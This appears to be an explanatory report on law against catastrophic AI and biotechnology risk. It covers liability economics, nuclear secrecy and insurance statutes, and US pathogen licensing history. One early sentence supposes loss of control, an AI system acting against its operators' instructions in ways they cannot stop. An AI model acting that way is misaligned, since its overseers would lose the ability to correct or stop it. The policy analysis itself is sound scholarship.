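# Legal instruments against catastrophic risk from AI and biotechnology: national security law, liability and regulation

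## The kinds of legal instrument and how to compare them

Catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage. Recent US bills and statutes set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Governments have used law against risks of this size since 1946, when the US Congress placed nuclear energy under federal control. Legislators and agencies later wrote rules for dangerous pathogens, companies that make DNA to order and, most recently, the most capable AI models.

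The harm could begin with an accident, such as a laboratory worker catching an engineered strain of influenza and carrying it home. It could also begin with misuse, if someone orders stretches of viral DNA, assembles them and releases the virus, perhaps with an AI model's help on the steps that normally require a trained virologist. Or an AI system could act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop, which specialists call loss of control.

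Almost all the knowledge, materials and software involved are dual-use, meaning that they can serve good ends or bad ones. Vaccine researchers and weapons developers may need the same virus. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, compares an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds around it. Dual use makes it hard to write one rule in advance for every use, and hard to decide afterwards who should pay for any harm. Catastrophes are also rare. There is no long record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate the odds, and a government that waited for one would act too late.

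### Four kinds of instrument

Licensing is the strictest kind of advance regulation. It forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so whoever wants to carry out the activity must start the process by applying. The authority can refuse, attach conditions, inspect, and later revoke permission. For instance, a US laboratory must register with the federal government before it may keep the bacterium that causes anthrax. Milder advance rules require a company to test a product before release or publish a safety plan, but let the company decide whether to go ahead.

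Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The victim starts the process by suing, and courts mostly award money. If a quarry's blasting cracks the house next door, the quarry pays for the damage. Expecting to pay also gives the quarry a reason to blast more carefully, so Curl and Rozenshtein class liability as both preventive and responsive.

Export and secrecy controls apply when something changes hands. The government lists items, software or technology and forbids their release to certain places or people without a licence. For example, a US chipmaker needs a licence to sell its most advanced AI processors to a buyer in China, even if nobody has shown that the buyer means harm.

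Emergency powers let the executive act faster or further than ordinary law allows, usually when danger is close or harm has begun. A president or minister triggers them by formally finding or declaring that a stated condition has been met. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make General Motors prioritize federal orders for ventilators.

Curl and Rozenshtein favour preventive rules most where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for any remedy to matter, and a pandemic or an attack on a power grid could be both. But preventive rules require officials to predict the harm, and with a general-purpose technology they may forbid a good deal that was harmless. Rules that respond to actual harm let society learn from it, but only after people have been hurt. The two approaches also differ in who bears the cost first. Developers pay to comply with preventive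 rules and pass the cost on to customers, while under liability the injured bear the loss and then seek compensation.

### The forms law can take

Any of these instruments can have a stronger or weaker legal basis, which determines whom it binds and how easy it is to undo.

A statute is passed by a legislature and can bind everyone in its jurisdiction. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Repealing a statute normally takes another vote, but courts can also block one, as federal courts did on free-speech grounds with election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California. A statute can also be delayed. Colorado enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and then postponed it until at least June 2026. Congress can also displace state law with federal law, which lawyers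 call preemption.

An agency makes a regulation using power that a statute gives it, and the regulation binds the people the statute covers. In the United States the agency must usually publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and it must follow much the same steps to withdraw the rule. A court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its power under the statute.

A president can issue or revoke an executive order more quickly than Congress can pass or repeal a statute. An order directs federal officials, and it can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 provided for reports on large computing clusters and identity checks on the customers of cloud providers. President Trump revoked it by another order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

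A funding condition binds only those who take the money. A university that accepts a federal research grant must follow the biosafety terms attached to it, while a company spending its own money can do the same experiment without following them. The funder can change the terms for the next round of grants without new legislation.

Judges also make law case by case, including most tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as careless injury. A ruling binds the parties to the case and guides lower courts in the same jurisdiction. A higher court can overturn it and a legislature can override it, but no official can simply withdraw it.

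### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out a way to choose between liability and advance regulation. Liability can be strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

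In theory, strict liability and negligence lead firms to take the same amount of care. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable firm bears that total itself, so it chooses that level. Under negligence, if the court sets the required care at the same level, the firm meets it, because spending slightly less would make it liable for all of *h* if an accident happened.

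Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does more of the risky activity than it would under strict liability, where it would bear their cost. Shavell notes that this excess matters more as the expected harm that remains despite due care grows, and that a negligence standard has trouble covering some choices, including those about research and development. For example, a court is more likely to ask whether a virologist wore the right protective suit than whether the experiment was worth doing.

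Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after harm occurs and regulation beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer can escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

A firm usually understands its own operations better than an official does, which favours liability because it leaves the decision about care with the firm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers a regulator that cannot tell firms apart and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is based on the average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. But sometimes the government knows more. It may know from intelligence work that a terrorist group wants a certain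 pathogen, when the laboratories holding it have no idea, and a regulator can then correct firms that underrate the danger.

Liability is a weaker instrument when firms that cause harm are likely to escape being sued. The harm may be hard to trace to its source, or so widely spread that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Harm from an outbreak could be both. If victims sue successfully only one time in four, a court can in principle restore the firm's incentive to take care by awarding four times the loss, which is one argument for punitive damages. This works only if the firm has enough money to pay them.

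Shavell suggests that liability may cost less to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive when they do happen, and he cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

That leaves the question of whether the injurer can pay, and for catastrophic risk it swamps the rest.

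### The firm that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof when a court could award more in damages than the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion does work that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year. Suppose also that a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the risk.

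| Per year | Society | Firm under strict liability | Firm under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without the precaution | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost with it | $500 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Saving | $500 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Price of the precaution | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

For society, the precaution is well worth taking, since it saves ten times what it costs. Under strict liability, the firm declines it because it would pay $50 million to save $5 million. Negligence gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive, as Shavell's model predicts. If a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, taking it frees the firm from all liability and saves it the full $10 million, which is still far less than the precaution costs.

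By the same arithmetic, the threat of a lawsuit would work only if a firm had at least $100 billion to lose under strict liability, or $50 billion under negligence. Some firms are worth that much, but share prices are a poor guide to what victims could collect, because a company's shares would soon lose value after it caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may not only take too little care but also take on projects it should avoid. Suppose the project earns the firm $200 million a year. The firm's expected liability is only $10 million, so it goes ahead, although on average the project costs everyone else $1 billion. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

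Insurance does not fix this by itself. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion a year, and the firm has no reason to buy the cover because 99 cents of every dollar would go towards losses it would never have paid. A government could make the cover compulsory, or bar firms with too few assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that asset rules can exclude firms whose work is worth having, and that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot see what precautions the firm takes. In the trillion-dollar case, an asset rule would exclude nearly every company.

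In theory, a tax set at expected harm would work better. The firm would owe $1 billion a year, which it might be able to pay, and taking the $50 million precaution would cut the tax by $500 million. But setting the tax requires knowing that the risk is 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows the risk of an engineered pandemic or a runaway AI system.

That ignorance also weakens the case for regulation. In Shavell's model, the best policy is generally to combine a regulatory minimum for all firms with liability that pushes the more dangerous ones beyond it. When firms can pay for only a small fraction of the harm, as in the trillion-dollar example, liability adds nothing to regulation. But the model also assumes that the regulator knows how much each precaution lowers the risk and how harm varies across firms. Without that knowledge, regulation may still be the better choice, but it could work badly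 because the standard is set far too high or too low.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) offers a separate reason for setting standards early. Courts make mistakes, and unpredictable verdicts deter firms from useful work. Safety standards set in advance can reduce this deterrent if compliance lowers the damages a firm might owe or, in some cases, rules out a lawsuit. If the standards are weak, however, firms that meet them would still be protected.

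Liability can also be judged by how well it compensates victims and how well it gives firms an incentive to prevent harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, criticizes writing on responsible AI for concentrating on prevention and neglecting how victims would be compensated, since no list drawn up in advance can include every risk. Shavell gives less weight to compensation, because ordinary insurance provides it more cheaply, and rests the case for liability largely on incentives. At catastrophic scale, liability struggles to serve either purpose. The victims of the $10 billion firm would recover at most one cent on the dollar. Tran notes that the state sometimes acts as the reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, which gets more money to victims but leaves taxpayers carrying the risk.

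### Questions to ask of every tool

Shavell developed his four considerations for firms that cause accidents. They are less useful for a terrorist, whom no damages award will deter, or for a president deciding whether to shut down a company's computers immediately. Comparing all four kinds of instrument requires simpler questions.

Legal instruments differ in whom they cover, what triggers them and how quickly they take effect. A condition on public funding does not cover privately funded laboratories, and an export rule may do nothing about a dangerous domestic buyer. An instrument that applies only after an injury cannot stop the first catastrophe, though it might discourage later ones. A new regulation can take years and a lawsuit longer, while an emergency order may take effect within hours.

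Legal instruments also differ in what must be proved and who must prove it. Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Licensing can require the applicant to satisfy the authority that the work is safe. An emergency order may need little more than an official's finding, perhaps based on secret evidence.

The last question is what prevents abuse of the instrument. An official who can act immediately on secret evidence can stop a real attack, but can also punish a company for its politics or help its competitor. Judicial review, an expiry date, a duty to report to the legislature and compensation for those wrongly stopped make such abuse harder, though some of them also slow the official's response to a real danger.

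## Nuclear-era precedents, 1946–1979

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, worked in secrecy. After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the technology and what others could say about it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also kept the project's tight rules on information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. In the 1950s Congress also passed laws for keeping patent applications secret and for insuring reactors, and the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration later used to demand reports from AI developers.

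### Restricted data

Unlike most government secrets, restricted data are classified without an official's decision. The 1954 Act defines them as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them. In theory, a physics student who worked out a bomb design at home from published papers would hold restricted data.

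Lawyers call such information "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that, under this theory, the government does not have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

The student breaks no law by having the idea, but the Act forbids anyone to communicate restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court to block the disclosure in advance. A rule this broad was workable in 1946 partly because a single government programme had produced most of the knowledge it covered.

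### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can cover any technology, but it applies only when someone seeks a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Patent Office notice, Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office will not publish the application or grant the patent. The inventor must also keep the invention secret, and wilful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison.

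An order expires after a year, but the agency can renew it a year at a time by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy, according to a further notice in the Federal Register (2026). President Truman's 1950 declaration of a national emergency kept the orders in force without renewal until the late 1970s.

At the end of September 2024 there were 6,471 secrecy orders in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Over the preceding year the office imposed 356 new orders, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and Air Force requested most of the new orders.

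None of the 356 orders applied to a private inventor working without government money, though 25 orders did in the previous year. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on such inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain a private citizen's speech in advance, and notes that the agencies had not released their current criteria. Courts have had few chances to rule on the question. In 2009 the government imposed secrecy on a method that a married couple, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, had devised to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They sued in 2014, and the government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before trial.

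Anyone who does not want a patent can easily avoid the Act. A company can keep its new technique as a trade secret, and a biologist can publish theirs.

### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the government used the restricted-data rule against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. He and his editors thought nuclear secrecy gave people a false sense of safety and kept them out of a debate they ought to be having.

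On 27 February the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that much of the text was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them that the magazine would publish the full article unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March federal trial judge Robert Warren barred publication until he could hold a fuller hearing.

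The government wanted a prior restraint, a court order that stops publication in advance. US courts are more suspicious of these orders than of almost any other limit on speech, and Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that there was a heavy presumption against one. But in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had left a narrow exception for national security, such as stopping a wartime newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. Warren decided that technical information about the hydrogen bomb was the modern equivalent of those sailing dates.

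He gave three reasons why the case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed two newspapers to print in 1971. The Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, he wrote, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment in that case. He put most weight on the third reason, that Congress had passed a statute specifically forbidding the disclosure of restricted data.

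Morland said everything in the article was already public. After reading the experts' statements, Warren found that some concepts vital to the bomb were not. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to select and combine the relevant facts. The government had gone further, arguing that it could censor public facts once someone had combined them into something dangerous enough.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would harm press freedom but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war, which no court could reverse. He called this the "disparity of risk". His argument for restraining speech rests on irreversibility, as does Curl and Rozenshtein's argument for preventive rules.

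Warren's findings of fact were more modest than that comparison suggests. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes heavy industry and a team of talented scientists. But he found that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, at a time when only five countries had the weapon. That finding fits poorly with his conclusion that the government had met the test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm, because a country that read the article would still have needed years to build a bomb. In effect, he let the size of the possible disaster make up for how little, and how slowly, the article might contribute to it, and the same reasoning could allow a court to suppress much ordinary virology.

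Before ruling on 26 March, he offered both sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. The offer failed, and he issued a preliminary injunction barring publication until the court decided the whole case.

In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction. Two government reports on hydrogen bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979) held that such a mistake did not put the reports in the public domain. He dismissed recent newspaper articles as too vague and speculative to count as public disclosure. But by suing, the government had shown readers that Morland was broadly right. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of a history by Alex Wellerstein,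 raises the possibility that the government may have revealed the secret by trying to suppress it.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, then set out much the same information in a letter to a US senator, and copies reached several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September the government obtained an order against one of them, Berkeley's student paper. On Sunday the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily under no such order, printed the letter with a diagram. The Justice Department moved to drop both cases on Monday. The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that the department's spokesman said the letter had exposed the concepts the government was trying to protect. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that by then the magazine's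 editor had put the legal bill at $150,000 and rising.

Warren had expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. Because the government dropped it, no higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own deductions secret, or whether a statute makes a prior restraint easier to justify. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. The case also left open whether the government could have punished the magazine after publication, which the Justice Department said it would consider. The restricted-data rule remains law, and later disputes over whether computer code counts as speech began without a Supreme Court ruling on the point.

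The injunction kept Morland's article out of print for about six months. It bound only the people named in it and those working for them, so it could be effective only until someone else worked out the same information and published it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Two days after Warren issued the injunction, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a different nuclear statute governed the resulting legal claims.

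When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, an accident could have bankrupted any of them, and insurers had almost no experience from which to set a price. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy a limited amount of private insurance. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the government would provide up to $500 million more at no cost to the owners. In return for carrying insurance, the industry got a cap on its total liability for any one accident. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that reactor owners pay into only after an accident.

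The amounts below come from the 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses US reactors.

| Damage from one accident | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second layer | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
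| Surcharge, if a court finds that the first two layers may fall short | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | Not fixed |

The cap is therefore a little over $16 billion, compared with $700 million in 1987. Private cover for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year. The pool could be slow to pay because owners have to contribute at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not specify a source of funds.

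A victim would normally sue under state law and might have to prove negligence. The Act removes most of that burden after a severe accident, making liability close to strict. If the NRC finds that a large release of radiation has done substantial harm beyond the site, which the Act calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the companies must waive several defences. They can no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, and they have less scope to argue that the victim sued too late. The victim still has to prove an injury and show that the accident caused it.

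The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not severe enough to trigger the waivers, but insurers still had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed lost wages for more than 600 individuals and households. They later settled a class action for economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. In total, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available.

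### Is the cap a subsidy?

Reactor owners pay for harm up to about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers bear the rest. EBSCO reports that critics argue nuclear power could not exist without this limit on liability, and that the limit puts other energy sources at a disadvantage. By Shavell's argument about judgment-proof firms, the cap should also weaken owners' incentive to take care.

Defenders of the cap answer that the nuclear industry would not have existed without it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes the liability limits as crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, and reports that the industry still considers them necessary for building new reactors. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, points out that the law also limits liability elsewhere, such as for oil spills and through bankruptcy.

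Bankruptcy is the most important example for the argument. Suppose an accident did $100 billion of damage and the owner had $5 billion in assets and insurance. Without the Act, victims would recover at most 5% of their losses. The Act would raise that to about 16% by requiring the owners of other reactors to contribute. In this case the cap does not reduce what victims recover, because the owner could not have paid more.

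The pool may weaken owners' incentive to take care more than the cap does. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and the 95 reactors would share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million each. The owner at fault would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. It would still have strong reasons to avoid an accident, since it would lose the reactor and face a clean-up so costly that the NRC requires $1.06 billion of separate insurance for it. Sharing the bill also gives owners a reason to watch one another. But the Act leaves prevention mostly to the NRC's licensing rules.

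Nobody can say with much confidence how large the subsidy is. The Congressional Research Service notes that no accident since 1957 has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. That record is good evidence about ordinary accidents, but the subsidy comes from rare accidents that would cost more than $16 billion, and seven decades without one is too short a period to show whether the chance is small or tiny. The case for a cap in 1957, when insurers had so little evidence, looks stronger than the case for keeping it until 2065, the expiry date Congress set in 2024. The claim that the industry still needs the cap comes mainly from the industry itself.

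### Nuclear material, code and DNA

Making a nuclear weapon takes plutonium or enriched uranium as well as a design. Both materials are hard to produce, and inspectors can measure a stock of either and check it against the records. Secrecy had failed when Morland's article finally appeared, but its readers still had neither the material nor a factory to make a weapon.

A DNA sequence can be stored as a file, and so can an AI model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can easily copy a file and leave the original in place, so a stock check would find nothing missing. The copy may also be much more useful to its holder than a bomb diagram. Someone who obtains a model's weights can run the model on rented computers without repeating the training. A viral sequence is less immediately useful, because turning it into a working virus takes skill and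 equipment, but some companies will make the DNA to order.

The Federation of American Scientists raised this problem in a brief to the court in the *Progressive* case. As Warren summarized it, the brief suggested that research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

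A born-classified rule for biology would come too late to protect much of the sensitive information, because scientists have already published the genomes of many dangerous viruses and copies are on servers around the world. The rule could restrict only new findings, many of which come from university laboratories that depend on open publication. The situation with the most capable AI models is in some ways closer to that of 1946, because a few organizations hold the important secrets. But those organizations are private companies, and once one of them releases a model's weights, the government cannot recall the copies. Controls on physical inputs, such as advanced chips and made-to-order DNA, are more likely to work, since officials can at least count shipments and identify customers.

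Price-Anderson has similar advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI or biotechnology. The NRC knows where all 95 reactors are and whom to bill. If five AI developers had to fund a $15 billion pool, each would owe $3 billion, and a pool of university laboratories might struggle to raise a small fraction of that. It is also usually obvious which reactor has failed, whereas after an outbreak investigators may never establish whether a virus came from a laboratory, let alone which one.

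## Licences and funding conditions for dangerous pathogens, 1974–2026

US laboratories must register with the federal government to keep anthrax bacteria. They do not need to register to make an unlisted virus more contagious, but they may be unable to use federal money for that work. Congress wrote the licensing rules after a mail-order fraud and a series of anthrax murders. The funding rules began with scientists who worried about what their own experiments might produce.

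### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, more than 180 states have promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because the organisms have both peaceful and military uses. A stock of anthrax bacteria can be lawful if it is kept for peaceful research, but keeping it for use in weapons breaches the treaty.

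The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether states comply. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may hold a veto. The Soviet Union held one, and after signing the convention it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the military's part until 1992.

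Member states spent the late 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories and still fail to catch cheats. The second objection is hard to answer because bacteria are much harder to inspect than plutonium. A weapons maker can destroy a stock before inspectors arrive and grow a new one from a single vial after they leave.

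The convention binds states, so each member needs a national law to bind private citizens. The US law is the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which President George H. W. Bush signed in May 1990. It set a penalty of up to life in prison for knowingly making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon. Prosecutors had to prove that purpose, so a person who kept plague bacteria at home without intending to use them as a weapon did not break the law.

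### From mail-order plague to the select agent programme

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician who belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier sent the vials but grew suspicious when Harris telephoned to complain about slow delivery. Police found the vials in the glove compartment of his car. Because owning the bacteria was legal, prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying on the order. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 18 months' probation.

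Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, a statute prompted mainly by the Oklahoma City bombing. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, the section required the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and set rules for transferring them and for training the people who handled them. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Sender and recipient both had to register, which would have stopped Harris's order. But a laboratory that already held anthrax and never shipped any did not have to report it.

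In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which many research laboratories used, but the government had no complete register of who held it. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores had come from.

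Before the investigation had finished, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which barred certain groups of people from possessing listed agents. The act also made it a crime to possess any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not reasonably justify, so prosecutors no longer had to prove intent to make a weapon. The 1996 rules had required registration only for transfers, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the requirement to possession and use. A companion statute, described in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, gave the Department of Agriculture a similar list for agents that threaten animals and plants. Together these laws created today's select agent programme, which the two departments run jointly.

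### What a registered laboratory must do

A university that wants to begin work on anthrax appoints a responsible official, who applies for registration and tells the programme which agents the university will hold, which rooms it will use, what work it will do and who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal, immigration and other records for grounds that disqualify them by law. These include a conviction for a serious crime, use of illegal drugs and, for most foreigners, citizenship of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism.

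Anthrax is in a smaller group of the most dangerous agents, along with plague, smallpox and Ebola. For these agents, the university must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for warning signs. Regulators added that duty in 2012 with the Ivins case in mind. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the sender was a trusted insider who would have passed a criminal records check.

The university must lock the agents away, record who enters and keep an inventory. It needs the programme's approval before each transfer. Staff must report a theft or loss immediately, even if they later find the missing vial. They must also report any release or exposure. Inspectors can arrive without notice. The programme can suspend a registration, and fines can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution. Someone who keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison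 for up to five years.

These duties apply only to agents on the list. Officials must review it every two years, but they can list only what somebody has already found or made. The first SARS virus caused an international outbreak in 2003, and officials did not list it until 2012. A newly engineered virus may not be on the list, however dangerous it is.

The list covers some DNA and RNA, including genetic material that can itself produce an infectious form of a listed virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticizes the programme for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern, which could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A buyer could order a listed virus in pieces and would not hold a select agent until joining them, so separate rules cover DNA orders.

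### Butler, the 2014 accidents and Reedley

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents arrived in Lubbock, and Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors brought 69 charges. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about payments from drug companies. Three of the counts concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania with a misleading label and without the proper export permission. He received a two-year sentence.

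Nobody ever established what had happened to the vials. Counting vials of living bacteria may not reveal a theft, because a thief can take a drop from one, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. Butler's prosecution may have discouraged other scientists from reporting losses. Researchers are legally required to report missing vials to the authorities, and Butler's report led to his imprisonment, although the jury did not convict him over the loss itself.

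Three accidents involving federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. Staff at the CDC's bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta used a method that did not reliably kill anthrax bacteria, then sent the samples to colleagues who handled them with little protection. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. A scientist clearing a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which held live virus. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu strain with the deadly H5N1 strain and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory.

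The anthrax samples had slipped through the controls because the rules did not apply to dead bacteria and left each laboratory to decide whether its bacteria were dead. In 2017 regulators began requiring laboratories to test their killing methods and record the results. The smallpox vials showed a simpler problem, which is that laboratories cannot register vials they have forgotten. The CDC helped run both the licensing programme and the laboratories that had made the mistakes, which did not help public confidence.

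In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory belonging to a company that sold medical tests. When local, state and federal officials searched it in 2023, they found nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, some with labels naming HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and the virus that causes Covid. The CDC reviewed the labels and found no sign of select agents. A House committee later criticized the agency for declining to test the samples and reported that one freezer had been labelled "Ebola". Prosecutors charged the man behind the company over his Covid tests but did not charge him over the pathogens.

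None of the pathogens named in the CDC's inventory needed a select agent registration. A US company needs no federal licence to possess HIV or tuberculosis bacteria. The select agent programme inspects only laboratories it knows about, and the government learned of this one because a hose drew attention to it.

### What the statutes cost researchers

*Pathogen Security* reports that two microbiologists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, objected early to the new laws. They warned that restrictions meant to prevent bioterrorism could slow research on treatments and vaccines, and so leave the country more vulnerable.

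In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) looked for that damage in the scientific literature. They counted papers and authors in anthrax and Ebola research before and after the laws, and mapped which institutions published together. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent, for comparison.

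After 2002, more scientists published more papers in the field, newcomers kept arriving, and institutions collaborated more. Research did not become concentrated in a few large centres, although some had expected it to. But authors left anthrax and Ebola research faster than before, a change not seen in *Klebsiella* research. American scientists collaborated more with foreign scientists on Ebola but less in one part of anthrax research, surprisingly the part that did not need live, virulent bacteria.

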